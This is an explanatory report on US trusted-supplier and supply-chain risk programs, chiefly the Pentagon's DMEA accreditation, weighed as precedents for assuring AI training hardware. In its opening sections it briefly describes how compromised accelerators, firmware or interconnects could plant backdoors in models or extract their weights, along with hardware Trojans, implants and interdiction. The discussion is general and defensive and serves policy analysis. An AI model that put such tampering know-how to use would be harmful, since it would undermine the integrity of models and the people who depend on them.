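# US government trusted-supplier and supply-chain risk programs as precedents for AI hardware assurance

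## What has to be checked in AI training hardware

The United States government runs several programs to keep tampered, counterfeit or adversary-controlled technology out of the systems its agencies use. Through them, officials accredit companies that make chips for the military, bar certain suppliers from federal contracts, and decide which electronic devices may be sold in the country. The people who wrote the rules had weapons, telephone networks and office computers in mind, and did not have to consider AI training hardware. If a developer says that the hardware on which it trains its models is free of tampering, could the government vouch for that through such a program?

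Training sets a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. For the largest models, it takes weeks or months on thousands of accelerators, which are processors specialized for AI arithmetic, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs). Anyone who secretly controls those machines could steal or change the model. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) lists corrupting models, planting backdoors and extracting information among the things that malicious circuits in an accelerator could do. The list describes possible attacks and does not count actual incidents.

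Governments already ask for this kind of assurance. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned the American chip designer NVIDIA to explain "backdoor safety risks" in its H20 accelerator, out of concern that someone could track the chips or switch them off remotely (Fortune, 2025). A company spokesperson said that NVIDIA's chips have no backdoors (Fox Business, *NVIDIA denies 'backdoors' in chips after China raises security concerns*). Outsiders cannot check that denial, though it may well be true, nor can they check an American developer's promise about its own data center.

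*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes how rival countries could verify an agreement to limit AI development by re-running part of each other's work in a data center that both trust. Both would need confidence that none of the many companies in the chip supply chain had introduced a vulnerability, and the paper leaves open how they would get it. Open-source processors offer some precedent, but they are far slower than current AI chips. The paper also says that hardware backdoors are not a major worry in most security settings, but matter here because the adversary may be a top-tier state. Even then, layers of ordinary security might be enough around chips nobody trusts. The case for certifying training hardware is therefore strongest where the feared attacker is a capable government, which is a demanding standard for any program to meet.

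### One server, from design to installation

To design the chips in an AI server, engineers describe the circuit in code, license ready-made blocks from other firms, and use software from still other firms to turn the design into a layout. An adversary inside any of these companies could add a hardware Trojan, a malicious change to a chip's circuit made during design or manufacture. The Trojan can stay inactive until a chosen signal triggers it. According to *AI-Assisted Hardware Security Verification* (2026), vulnerabilities introduced before fabrication can remain undetected into deployment, and engineers still look for them largely with labor-intensive simulation and related methods.

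A mask shop then converts the layout into photomasks, the stencils that a factory, or foundry, uses to print the circuit onto silicon wafers. Someone with access to the masks could alter the circuit after the designers had approved it, and the designers' own files would not show the change. According to NVIDIA's *2026 Annual Report* (2026), outside companies handle every phase of its manufacturing, mainly in Asia, and TSMC and Samsung are among those that make its wafers. Most chip designers also rely on outside foundries. *Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2025), from the federal standards institute NIST, notes that they depend on offshore foundries most heavily for the most advanced chips. It also grades how severe the Trojan threat becomes when parties in the chain collude, which matters for any inspection scheme because one company's check on another is worth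 little if the two are working together.

NVIDIA buys memory from a different set of firms, SK Hynix, Micron and Samsung. The memory holds the model's weights while the processor works on them. Memory chips contain control circuits as well as storage, and a malicious change to those circuits could corrupt or expose the data passing through. A packaging plant then joins the processor and its memory into a single component. Workers there handle bare dies, the separate pieces of silicon cut from a wafer, and a worker could swap a die or add another before the package is sealed.

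The finished accelerator goes onto a printed circuit board, next to many smaller parts from other makers. At this stage, an adversary can compromise the hardware without altering a chip's circuitry. A board maker could add a component or reroute a connection to create an implant, which is a malicious part or firmware change added to a board or server after its chips are made. Patterson (2024), in *Ex-DoD Official Says Chinese-Made PCBs Plague U.S. Systems*, reports that Al Shaffer, a former deputy undersecretary of defense, believes Chinese-made boards in military systems and power grids probably give China kill switches. Shaffer's own words were more conditional. He said that if a foreign board contained a remote kill switch, its maker could control the grid. His statement describes the exposure fairly, but it is not evidence that anyone has found such a switch.

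Two kinds of component on the board, the management controller and the network card, are computers in their own right. The management controller lets administrators start, monitor and update a server remotely, and it keeps running when the main processor is off. The network card moves data between servers and has its own processor. Both run firmware, the low-level software that a device stores in its own memory and loads before the operating system starts. Malicious firmware on a management controller could monitor or alter the machine from below the operating system. Ordinary security tools miss it because they work at the level of the operating system or above (Cybersecurity News, 2026). Unlike the rest of the server, firmware keeps changing after delivery because the maker updates it. An attacker who got into the maker's update system could therefore compromise a server that was clean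 when it arrived.

Contract manufacturers, among them Hon Hai, Wistron and Fabrinet in NVIDIA's case, assemble and test the final products. The most likely problem at this stage may be plain fraud. Counterfeiters pass off parts as another maker's product, or old parts as new, usually for money. Onur Aksoy of Florida received 78 months in prison for an operation that sold fraudulent and counterfeit Cisco networking equipment over many years, according to the Justice Department's *CEO of Dozens of Companies Sentenced to 78 Months in Prison*. Channel Futures' *Fake Cisco Equipment Trafficker Gets Prison Sentence, Must Pay $100 Million* reports that the equipment ended up in hospitals, schools and sensitive military systems, including platforms that support fighter jets. If a profiteer can get counterfeits into military systems without any help from a state, purchasing controls alone will not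 stop an intelligence service.

Servers can also be altered through interdiction, which means intercepting goods on the way to a buyer, altering them and sending them on. The best public evidence of interdiction comes from the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency. In a leaked internal NSA article, *Stealthy Techniques Can Crack Some of SIGINTs Hardest Targets*, an official describes staff opening parcels, installing beacons in the devices, repackaging them and returning them to transit. The official ranks such operations among the most productive of the agency's hacking unit. Crouse (2025), in *US Reportedly Hid Trackers in Shipments to Monitor AI Chips*, relays a Reuters report that US authorities hid location trackers in selected shipments of AI hardware, in the packaging and sometimes inside Dell and Super Micro servers. The authorities were looking for smugglers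 and had no reason to interfere with what the machines compute, but a hostile party could use the same access to do so.

While technicians install the server at the data center, anyone with physical access can reach the link between the accelerator and the rest of the machine. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* cites an attack in which an adversary with this access extracts entire models by reading unencrypted traffic on that link.

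Checking AI training hardware involves more than checking a single server. NVIDIA's Vera Rubin system, which went into full production in 2026, groups servers into a unit of 40 racks with 1,152 GPUs. The unit contains seven types of NVIDIA chip for computing, networking and storage, including the GPU, which gets nearly all the attention. By NVIDIA's count, the unit has nearly 20,000 NVIDIA dies in all. NVIDIA (2026) announced in May that its partners build Vera Rubin in more than 350 factories across 30 countries.

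### Five things a program can check

A program meant to protect a buyer from these risks can examine five things, and the differences between them matter more than you would guess from the programs' names.

A supply-chain check can look at who owns the supplier. Lawyers and analysts can do this from corporate records, without inspecting any hardware. In June 2026 the Pentagon added more than 60 firms to its list of Chinese military companies, bringing the total to 188. Among the companies on the list, TechInsights' *Compliance Monitor Commentary* (2026) names two memory makers, YMTC and CXMT, the foundry SMIC, and a supplier of the optical parts that connect servers. Officials can list a company as a Chinese military company without finding anything wrong with its chips, so a company's presence on or absence from the list doesn't show whether its chips are good.

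An assessor can look at how a site is run, including who works there, who can enter, how staff handle design files, and what happens to scrap. If the assessor is satisfied, the organization receives an accreditation, a formal finding that it and its processes meet set requirements. NVIDIA says it uses suppliers with certification from the International Organization for Standardization in areas such as fabrication and quality control. Such certificates give some assurance that a supplier works carefully, but they don't show that its engineers are loyal.

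Provenance is the record of where a part came from and who has held it since. A good record exposes many counterfeits, because the forger has to invent a history. But it depends on honest entries, and even a perfect record can't rule out a Trojan inserted in a genuine part at the factory.

Engineers can check in a laboratory whether a chip matches its design by testing its behavior, or by taking it apart and comparing its layers with the design files. These checks supply much of what specialists call hardware assurance, which is evidence that a device does what it should and contains no malicious function. However, comparing a chip with its design won't reveal a Trojan that an adversary put into the design itself, because the chip would still match.

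The last thing to check is whether anyone altered the device in transit. Seals and escorts help, as does attestation, in which the device produces a signed report of its identity and firmware and the buyer compares the report with expected values. The report can reveal altered firmware, but it may not reveal an added component that does not affect the firmware.

If the NSA had intercepted a Cisco router after it left the factory, the router could have passed all of these checks and still reached its buyer with an implant. The supplier is an American company, its factory may have followed every procedure, the records correctly trace the router to Cisco, and the router matched its design when it left the plant. Cisco could not have warned anyone. "If this indeed occurred, it happened without Cisco's knowledge or permission," a company spokesman said in TechRadar's *If the US government tapped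 Cisco routers*. Cisco also complained, in its *Customer Recommendations*, that the leaked material identified no specific product or technique, so the public cannot tell which routers the agency altered, if any. Cisco responded to the possibility of interception by sending equipment to fake addresses, as Schneier (2015) describes in *Cisco Shipping Equipment to Fake Addresses to Foil NSA Interception*. Checking only for tampering in transit would also be insufficient, because a crate with an unbroken seal can contain hardware that was compromised at the factory.

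### What to ask of each program

What a program proves depends on what it examines, who examines it, what evidence they use, how often they check, which units they cover, and what happens when something fails.

A recent smuggling case shows why the evidence used to check hardware matters. In the Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, prosecutors allege that three people diverted American-made AI servers to China through a company in Southeast Asia, which had bought about $2.5 billion worth of them. When the manufacturer audited the company's warehouse in August 2025, the real servers were already gone and had been replaced with non-working replicas in the manufacturer's boxes. Some of these replicas were used again for an inspection by the US Department of Commerce, after one defendant, Ting-Wei Sun, and a broker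 had used a hair dryer to move labels and serial-number stickers onto them. Sun pleaded guilty to four counts in October 2026 (AsiaOne, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, 2026). Another defendant, the Super Micro co-founder Wally Liaw, denies the charges (Constantin, *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, 2026).

No one in that case is accused of tampering with a chip. An inspector who counts boxes and reads serial numbers checks only the labels. Switching on one of the replicas would have shown that it was fake, but a working server with an implant would also turn on, so detecting the implant would require much stronger evidence.

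Who does the examining matters because a supplier's statement about itself, a report by an assessor the supplier pays, and a test in a government laboratory deserve different amounts of trust. How often they examine the hardware matters because each firmware update makes a finding from the day of purchase less useful. Some programs approve a factory or a product model, while others examine the machine a developer actually installed. If inspectors test only some machines, how much they learn about the rest depends on the size of the sample. The consequence of failure may be a lost contract, an order to remove installed equipment, or a recommendation that the buyer is free to ignore.

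Specialists have not yet agreed on a common standard for any of these checks. In August 2026 the NSA published a catalog that sorts threats to custom chips into 18 categories, according to Intelligence Community News' *NSA releases guidance to address threats in ASIC development*. A week later, NIST published its *Workshop Report on Rolling Next-Generation Secure Hardware into Standards* (2026), which covers a January meeting where participants from industry, universities and government asked for shared terminology, tiers of assurance, and guidance on AI hardware in particular.

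For now, a developer who wanted government assurance would have to rely on one of five main programs, all of which serve other purposes. The Defense Microelectronics Activity, part of the Department of War (until 2025 the Department of Defense), accredits trusted suppliers for particular steps in making chips. *Beyond Trusted*, a 2026 post by the chip company Rambus on Design & Reuse, lists design, fabrication, packaging and testing among those steps. NIST publishes guidance for organizations on managing supply-chain risks. The Federal Acquisition Security Council, an interagency group, can recommend orders that keep a supplier's products out of federal systems or remove those already there. Section 889 of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2019 bars agencies from buying certain telecommunications and video surveillance equipment from Huawei and other named Chinese companies, and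 from contracting with firms that use it. The Federal Communications Commission keeps a Covered List of communications equipment that poses an unacceptable risk to national security. It refuses to authorize new equipment on that list, and most electronic devices need its authorization before they can be imported or sold in the United States.

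## How the Pentagon accredits trusted chip suppliers

The Pentagon began accrediting chip suppliers after finding that it could not afford to make its own advanced chips. In 1990 the NSA opened a chip plant, the Special Processing Laboratory, which National Semiconductor ran, according to the Potomac Institute's *A Recent History of US Semiconductor Policy* (2025). But a chip plant needs new equipment every few years to keep up with the industry, and I-Connect007's *Defense Speak Interpreted* describes how the rising cost led the government to abandon such a plant.

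By 2002 chipmakers seemed to be planning most of their new state-of-the-art plants outside the United States, and Congress was asking whether a government-owned foundry would help. The Pentagon asked the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research center that advises it, which concluded that such a foundry would be far too expensive. *Integrated Circuits Supply Chain Issues in a Global Commercial Market*, Cohen's (2007) testimony to Congress for the institute, compares the revenue a plant needs with the Pentagon's demand for chips. As a rule of thumb, a plant makes business sense if it brings in three times its construction cost every year, so a $5 billion plant needs $15 billion in annual revenue. The Pentagon and its contractors bought about $1 billion of military and aerospace chips a year, plus perhaps $2 billion to $4 billion of ordinary commercial ones.

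The NSA had meanwhile been negotiating a "take or pay" contract with IBM to make chips for the agency's own use. The government would pay for an agreed amount of production whether or not it used it. A Department of Defense budget document lists ten one-year options, running to fiscal year 2013. Cohen's institute recommended opening the deal to the whole department, and in 2004 it became the Trusted Foundry Program, managed by a new NSA office, the Trusted Access Program Office. *Trusted Defense Microelectronics* (Mak, 2015), testimony for Congress's audit agency, the GAO, explains that no other company based in the United States could supply the advanced chips the government needed in a trusted setting. IBM tightened security at its plants, as the contract required, and became the first accredited supplier.

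The program was about supply as much as security. Defense orders are too small to interest most manufacturers, so the new office combined them, putting several designs on one wafer and splitting the fixed costs among the designs' owners. In fiscal year 2006 it ran 13 shared wafers with an average of 15 designs on each. By its own estimate, the program had saved customers more than $160 million compared with spot prices.

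However, the contract covered only one company's work. Military equipment also uses many older kinds of chip, and every wafer still needs packaging and testing after it leaves the foundry. Most packaging had moved abroad by then. Cohen told Congress that it made little sense to go to great lengths for trusted chips and then ship them to a foreign company for packaging. The Pentagon therefore widened the program to other suppliers. Mak dates the change to 2006, when the Defense Microelectronics Activity (DMEA), a Pentagon engineering center in California, finalized criteria for accrediting them. By March 2007 six companies were accredited and eight more were going through the process.

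### Becoming a trusted supplier

A company needs a security clearance to be accredited, and it can't simply ask for one. Before anyone can sponsor the company, the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which clears contractors, must agree that it has a legitimate need for classified information, according to ClearanceJobs' *Entity Vetting, Facility Clearances, and FOCI* (2023). Many contractors get a sponsor by winning classified work. A chip company may have no classified work, so the Defense Microelectronics Activity (DMEA) can request the clearance instead under the Department of Defense's Instruction 5200.44, *Protection of Mission Critical Functions to Achieve Trusted Systems and Networks* (2024).

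DMEA sponsors the clearance through a cooperative research agreement with the company. The company pays for the agreement and for the security measures and staff that accreditation requires, according to the Department of Defense's 2014 report to Congress, *Assured Microelectronics Policy*.

The facility clearance is a finding that the government can trust the company with classified information. The company's key managers must first obtain personal clearances at the same level or higher, and the company must sign a security agreement with the department (Cooley GO's *Facility Security Clearance Basics* describes the paperwork). About 12,500 contractor facilities held a clearance in 2023, so a clearance alone doesn't make a chip plant unusual.

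DCSA also checks whether foreigners own, control or influence the company, starting from a form on which the company declares its foreign interests. Foreign ownership doesn't rule a company out. GlobalFoundries, the foreign-owned company that took over IBM's chip plants in 2015, won accreditation for its factory in Malta, New York, as Silicon Semiconductor's *U.S. Government accredits GlobalFoundries* reports. Accredited sites can also be outside the United States. In 2017 they included a packaging plant in Quebec and a foundry in Sydney. But Cohen warned that large companies based abroad would not readily be able to clear their plants and staff. TSMC and Samsung, which make NVIDIA's wafers, are both large companies based abroad.

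DMEA audits the company's procedures, and the Defense Security Service, now part of DCSA, inspects its premises, according to I-Connect007. Many of DMEA's requirements are ordinary good management practices with security added. *Building Mission Assurance with Trusted Suppliers* (Chesebrough, 2024), a presentation on the program's behalf, lists cleared sites and staff, process controls, internal and external audits, and systems for managing quality and tracking design versions. The supplier also needs a chain-of-custody plan to account for the chips and materials in its care. Staff log the materials and the people who handle them, and keep the work in sight (Chesebrough, 2023, *Building Mission Assurance with Trusted Suppliers*).

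Accreditation covers specific activities at a specific site, not everything the company does there, because most of these companies also run ordinary production for commercial customers alongside their trusted production. GlobalFoundries, for instance, offers a commercial flow, a flow for export-controlled work and a trusted flow. A buyer who orders from an accredited foundry without asking for the trusted flow may get chips made without any of the extra controls.

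DMEA also sorts accreditations into categories. GlobalFoundries' factory in Malta is in Category 1A, the one suppliers usually advertise. Category 1B has covered more limited arrangements. In 2016, for example, Jazz Semiconductor held it for access to a foundry process that customers could use only for unclassified chips.

Under Instruction 5200.44, DMEA reviews each accreditation every year. The Instruction doesn't give grounds or a procedure for withdrawing accreditation, though a company that lost its facility clearance almost certainly couldn't stay accredited. It also doesn't provide for re-examining chips that a supplier delivered before failing a review. Officials who discover or suspect tampering must notify the NSA and the Pentagon's intelligence office, but a failed review might show only that the supplier had become careless, leaving officials unsure whether anyone had used the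 lapse to tamper with chips.

The program has grown slowly in recent years. DMEA's list had 62 facilities in July 2014, 80 in September 2022, and 83 in both September 2023 and September 2024. The list counts sites, though Chen and Shen's *US DoD authorizes 83 domestic firms* treats the 83 listed in 2024 as separate companies. The 83 sites that Chesebrough reported in 2023 belonged to 51 companies, three universities and four government organizations. Sixteen of the sites were foundries, and together the 83 sites held 193 accreditations for individual services.

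### One chip through an accredited chain

Suppose the Air Force needs a custom chip for a radar. A design house lays out the circuit, and an aggregator may combine the layout with other customers' designs so they can share a wafer. One supplier prepares the data for the photomasks and another makes them. After the foundry prints the wafers, another supplier may process them further before they go to a packaging plant and then to a test house. DMEA accredits suppliers for each of these eight activities. It also accredits brokers, which arrange all the steps for customers who don't want to deal with each supplier separately.

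In October 2017, the Air Force could have assembled a chip supply chain from companies accredited for their respective steps: BAE Systems in Manassas, Virginia, for design; Photronics in Allen, Texas, for masks; GlobalFoundries in Essex Junction, Vermont, for wafers; IBM's plant in Bromont, Quebec, for packaging; and Integra Technologies in Wichita, Kansas, for testing. Customers must request the trusted flow at every stage (Chesebrough, 2022, *Building Hardware Assurance with Trusted Suppliers*), so the Air Force would have had to request it from each company.

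If the process works, cleared people handle the chip at every stage, and each supplier can show what it received, what it did and where it sent the result. DMEA promises this "chain of custody" for both classified and unclassified chips on its *Trusted Supplier Program* page.

If the Air Force saved money by using an unaccredited packaging plant, the design, masks and wafers would be as trustworthy as before, but a worker at the plant could replace a genuine die with an altered one. The accredited test house would receive sealed packages and check whether they behave as specified, so a well-made substitute would pass. The records from Virginia, Texas and Vermont would all be accurate, but the Air Force could no longer be sure that they describe the chips in its radar.

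A gap earlier in the chain does a different kind of damage. If an unaccredited mask shop added a Trojan to the masks, the foundry in Vermont would print it on every wafer while following every procedure, and the packaging plant would protect the compromised chips. If the design house were the weak point, the rest of the chain would protect a compromised design from theft. An accredited supplier promises to handle its own step properly, but it usually can't check the work it receives from the previous step.

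The chain also ends before the chip is in use. The chip still has to go onto a circuit board, often with firmware, and few companies that do this work are accredited. In 2017, Mercury Systems was the only accredited commercial maker of embedded computing boards, according to Global Military Communications' *US Department of Defense expands Mercury Systems trusted supplier accreditation* (2017).

### Which chips the rule covers

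Accreditation matters partly because military buyers cannot ignore it. In January 2004, the Pentagon issued interim guidance telling managers of its most critical systems to use only trusted foundry services for custom chips, according to DAU's *Trusted IC Supplier Accreditation Program* (2011). The department made this a standing rule in 2012 with Instruction 5200.44, which it reissued in February 2024.

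The rule requires the department to buy a chip, and related services such as packaging, from a trusted supplier using DMEA-accredited processes when two conditions are met. First, the chip must go into a national security system, a system for which a breach would have a high impact, or one that officials consider critical to a military or intelligence mission. Second, the chip must be designed and made to order, or tailored for a specific military use.

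The 2024 text also lets the head of the military department or defense agency concerned approve another source if no trusted supplier is available. That official must first consider the risks, weighing matters such as intelligence about the supplier and ways to test the product. DMEA, which might be expected to defend its own program, does not make the decision. The corresponding paragraph in the earlier version, the Department of Defense's *Protection of Mission Critical Functions to Achieve Trusted Systems and Networks* (2012), as amended in 2018, had no such exception. Rambus, in its post about the NSA's new guidance on custom chips, describes the same arrangement as a duty to use accredited suppliers unless a program requests a waiver.

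The rule binds the department but not its contractors, who buy most of the chips. Chesebrough therefore advises program offices to write the requirement into their contracts and make sure it also applies to subcontractors. Without that clause, a contractor could buy from an unaccredited source without breaching its contract. Program offices can also demand a source protection plan, which records the approved strategy for obtaining trusted custom chips (GlobalSpec's *Customized Microelectronics Devices Source Protection Plan* gives the official description).

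The trusted-supplier rule in Instruction 5200.44 applies only to custom and tailored chips, so it doesn't cover commercial off-the-shelf chips, which anyone can buy, even though the instruction lists no exemption for them. Officials must still manage the risk from off-the-shelf parts in critical systems, for example by requesting an intelligence assessment of the supplier or testing the product for vulnerabilities. In 2014 the Department of Defense told Congress that accredited or otherwise qualified suppliers did not offer the vast majority of off-the-shelf products. As a "less reliable, but viable" alternative, it suggested buying from original American manufacturers and their authorized distributors.

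Most military chips are in this position. Custom-manufactured chips made up less than 2 percent of the microcircuits that the department acquired in 2014. The share is higher among logic chips, which are more tempting targets. According to a presentation in the archive of NDIA, the defense industry's association, about 10 percent of logic chips were custom and about 72 percent were non-custom, largely field-programmable gate arrays, which customers configure after manufacture. The presentation also reported that the department had no trusted supply chain for these non-custom chips.

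Cohen argued that mass-produced chips are less of a concern than custom military ones. An adversary who alters a custom military chip knows roughly where it will end up, and only a small group of users will ever test it. Millions of people use an ordinary memory chip, so an alteration is more likely to be discovered and harder to aim at a particular victim. Cohen also suggested that the military buy mass-produced chips anonymously. This reasoning is weaker for AI accelerators, because a few companies buy them in enormous numbers for a well-known purpose. An adversary who altered a whole production run could expect to reach at least one of those companies.

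An AI accelerator sold on the open market is an off-the-shelf product. The Pentagon could put one in a weapon without using a trusted supplier, as long as it dealt with the risk another way. If NVIDIA tailored a version for a military purpose, the trusted-supplier rule would apply to that version. A private developer's data center is not a Pentagon system, so the rule wouldn't cover the hardware there even if the developer had designed its own chips.

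### What an accreditation proves

DMEA's definition of "trusted" is narrower than the everyday meaning. On its program page, the word refers to confidence that comes from "assessing the integrity of the people and processes" behind a chip. DMEA also promises there that trusted sources will prevent tampering, keep designs confidential and maintain supply. Accreditation doesn't fully support that promise, because it shows only that DMEA and DCSA examined the people and procedures at a site and found them satisfactory. DMEA does not examine each chip before the supplier ships it.

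Accreditation makes several of the attacks from the previous section much harder. An outsider can't easily enter the plant, a counterfeiter would have to break into a documented chain of custody, and nobody can get a job at the relevant machine without a background investigation. Accreditation also protects secrets, which testing cannot do. A laboratory may be able to confirm that a chip is genuine, but not that nobody copied its design along the way.

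Insiders are harder to deal with because a clearance rests on what investigators could find out about a person's past, and the person may later run into debt, come under pressure or change sides. Someone who works on the trusted flow also knows which checks to expect. Cohen recommended the program to Congress but listed insider threats at American suppliers among the problems the Pentagon had yet to solve. Logs and line-of-sight monitoring help, since a person working alone would also have to deceive colleagues. They are less useful against a designer whose job is to change the circuit and who can make a malicious change look ordinary.

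Flaws can also enter through circuit blocks and design software that an accredited design house gets from companies nobody has assessed. If a block contains a Trojan, the design house can follow its accredited process and still deliver a compromised chip. The Pentagon appears to recognize this gap, since a newer Department of Defense instruction, *Assured Access to Trusted Microelectronics* (2025), treats a strategy for third-party designs separately from the use of an accredited supplier. According to Rambus, the NSA's new guidance also covers risks in activities and suppliers outside the accredited processes.

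The program's defenders argue that it is better to control the people and places involved, so that nobody gets the chance to tamper, than to examine finished chips. Chesebrough quotes William Lynn, a former deputy secretary of defense, who wrote that tampering is "almost impossible to detect and even harder to eradicate." In its 2014 report, the Department of Defense told Congress that conventional tests catch damaged markings and crude counterfeits but will not find deliberately hidden flaws. The most developed forms of more advanced methods, such as taking a chip apart, can detect malicious functions, but they are slow and need specialized skills and equipment.

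Chesebrough can be expected to argue strongly for the program, since his employer does outreach for it, but his argument has merit. Preventing a Trojan is easier than finding one among billions of transistors, and people who know that colleagues are watching and that records will be kept have a reason not to insert one. But the argument also implies that the program's success is hard to measure. If tampering is almost impossible to detect, the absence of known Trojans in chips from accredited suppliers is weak evidence that accreditation works.

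The Pentagon's own advisers have been unwilling to depend on accreditation alone. The Defense Science Board's *Cyber Supply Chain* study again rejected a government-owned foundry as too expensive, and recommended a strategy for using commercial foundries that "does not rely exclusively on trust." The 2025 instruction moves in this direction. Military buyers must still use accredited suppliers for custom chips when they can, but they may also meet their needs through "evidence-based assurance," which means justifying confidence in a chip with data such as test results and its security features. They can count the use of an accredited supplier as part of that evidence.

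## Access to advanced chipmaking through trusted suppliers

Becoming a trusted supplier is voluntary, and chipmakers that do so accept clearances and audits to get military business. Leading-edge companies, those with the newest and densest manufacturing processes, have little reason to accept. *Strategies to Enable Assured Access to Semiconductors for the Department of Defense* (2024), a National Academies study that Congress requested, reports that leading chipmakers do not seek defense work and sometimes avoid it. Orders are small, weapons take years to develop, purchasing is slow, and security and export rules add further burdens.

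### Why small orders matter

Developing a chip for the consumer market can cost up to $1 billion, according to a National Academies study. That comes to $100 per chip if 10 million are made, but $100,000 per chip for a Pentagon order of 10,000, before manufacturing costs. Even with an order of 100,000, development would cost $10,000 per chip. Sharing wafers lowers the cost of manufacturing but not of design. The study concludes that attempts to pool military demand have largely failed, and that the Pentagon would struggle to produce competitive designs even if a modern plant made its chips for free.

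Since Cohen's testimony, the cost of a new leading-edge plant has risen to tens of billions of dollars, and military contracts are still small by comparison. In September 2023 the Department of Defense signed a ten-year contract with GlobalFoundries, with a ceiling of $3.1 billion and an initial award of $17.3 million (GlobalFoundries, 2023). If the department spent the full amount, it would pay an average of $310 million a year, about 1.5 percent of the cost of a $20 billion plant.

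Military buyers also want the same chip for decades because weapons stay in service that long. Commercial manufacturers move on to new processes within a few years. The Pentagon was once a big enough customer to shape how the industry developed, but Mak told Congress that by 2015 the Pentagon's requirements had very little influence on the market.

### IBM hands over its plants

For ten years the Pentagon relied on IBM alone for its most advanced trusted chips. In October 2014 IBM announced plans to transfer its chip plants to GlobalFoundries, a U.S.-based company with foreign owners. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, an interagency body that reviews foreign purchases of American companies, approved the transfer, and the companies completed it in July 2015. Many members of the House committee that held a hearing in October 2015 doubted that the military could keep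 its superiority in leading-edge chips, according to the hearing record.

By August 2014 DMEA had accredited 63 suppliers besides IBM, 15 of which could fabricate chips, but Mak testified that none of them offered leading-edge technology that met the department's needs. Industry officials told the GAO that military customers had made little use of the other suppliers for this reason. The GAO counted any process of 90 nanometers or smaller as leading-edge, even though commercial manufacturers had been using 90-nanometer processes for about a decade.

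The GAO considered whether the department could use another accredited supplier, an American-owned plant with advanced technology, or a plant abroad. It found no near-term alternative to IBM's former plants. The longer-term options included better ways to verify chips, new manufacturing methods and a government-owned plant, and all of them carried risks.

The department's strategy was meant to keep out malicious circuits and protect secrets, but it did not address the possibility that its only supplier might leave the business. The Defense Science Board had warned in 2005 that officials handled supply problems only as they arose. In 2025 the Potomac Institute reached a similar conclusion about the department's record since 1980, finding that it had funded chip research early but made supply policy in reaction to events.

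Accreditation doesn't oblige a company to keep its plants or invest in newer ones, although DMEA promises to maintain supply. Flawless audits would not have changed IBM's decision.

The Pentagon kept its supply because GlobalFoundries kept the Vermont plant in the program, and the company later added its factory in Malta, New York. IBM also still has a role. In March 2024 it won a ten-year contract worth up to $576 million to help DMEA secure the production of commercial chips for military use (Cooper, 2024, *IBM Secures $576M DMEA Contract for Semiconductor Supply Chain Support*). The work will take place in Vermont, New York and Canada, so IBM is probably helping to secure plants that GlobalFoundries now owns.

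### Paying for access

DMEA accredits suppliers and also arranges access to them. Its Trusted Access Program Office, which began at the NSA, negotiates contracts that let military customers use a company's plants. The 2023 GlobalFoundries contract provides access to DMEA-accredited plants. The newer programs aim to provide access to more advanced technology.

The National Academies favor this direction. In their study, they urge the department to become a "fast follower" that adopts commercial technology as soon as it appears instead of trying to maintain a separate defense industry. They also say the department will have to accept more risk than it is used to.

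Intel has been the main partner. In 2021 it began work on Rapid Assured Microelectronics Prototypes – Commercial (RAMP-C), a Pentagon program to prepare its 18A manufacturing process for outside customers. eeNews Europe's *More Intel military customers for 18A process* describes 18A as a competitor to TSMC's 2-nanometer process. *Pentagon to oversee $3 billion effort to strengthen microchip supply* (Albon, 2024) says the program was meant to show that the military could use the most advanced technology securely without depending on a closed plant of its own.

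RAMP-C paid companies to make test chips before Intel's 18A process was ready. NVIDIA, Microsoft, IBM and Qualcomm took part in the early phases, and the defense contractors Boeing and Northrop Grumman joined in 2023. Stu Pann, who then ran Intel's foundry business, said the money let companies work with design kits they would normally have considered too immature, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel closes out RAMP-C production pilot that paid Nvidia and others*. In return, Intel learned how potential customers rated the process on power, performance, area and cost.

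Intel announced in July 2026 that it had completed RAMP-C. It said defense companies had produced and tested early prototypes and could now move to volume production. The announcement does not give the program's cost or name any company that has ordered production chips. It calls Intel's manufacturing "trusted" several times but doesn't mention accreditation by DMEA. RAMP-C gave its participants access to 18A, but there is no sign that it gave them an accredited supplier.

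A larger program, Secure Enclave, funds production. In September 2024 the government awarded Intel up to $3 billion to expand "trusted manufacturing" of leading-edge chips for government use (Intel, 2024). The money came from the CHIPS and Science Act, the 2022 law that subsidizes chipmaking in the United States. The Pentagon manages the program with the Department of Commerce and intends it to cover the design, fabrication and packaging of military chips. The government and Intel finalized the award that November, together with $7.86 billion for Intel's commercial plants. Officials had proposed $8.5 billion for those plants but reduced the amount because Congress required Secure Enclave to draw on funds from the same law.

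The terms changed again in August 2025, when the government agreed to buy $8.9 billion of Intel's stock. It would pay with $5.7 billion in grants that Intel had not yet received and $3.2 billion from Secure Enclave. Intel said it would still meet its Secure Enclave obligations. The government now has a financial interest in a company whose security its officials may have to judge. They could still judge it honestly, but a rival chipmaker or a foreign government would have reason to discount the result.

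Secure Enclave pays for capacity and for extra security when Intel handles military work. Those may be quite valuable, and Intel could use them to meet DMEA's requirements later. But the award doesn't accredit Intel, even if the announcement uses the word "trusted", and an outsider can't tell from the award what anyone has inspected.

Intel can already make government chips with its newest process, 18A. *Intel's new space-grade Starfire chip is a Panther Lake SoC* (James, 2026) describes a chip for the US government that combines an 18A processor with graphics circuits made on an older process, Intel 3. Starfire performs at most 75 trillion operations per second, compared with thousands of trillions for an accelerator used to train large models.

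DMEA's latest effort is open to several manufacturers. In late June 2026, it invited offers for Rapid Assured Access, a set of contracts worth up to $500 million in total, with offers due by July 27. The contracts will fix terms in advance so that military customers can place orders quickly. DMEA can add more companies as technology changes. *DMEA Issues Solicitation for Potential $500M Rapid Assured Access Contract Vehicle* (Jamison, 2026) reports that bidders must run foundries in the continental United States that are already qualified for production, and must offer design kits, ready-made circuit blocks, and support with testing and packaging.

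Jamison does not list accreditation as a requirement, so this program also seems intended to provide access. A winning bidder without accreditation could sell to the military, but anyone buying a custom chip from it for a critical system would still need an exception.

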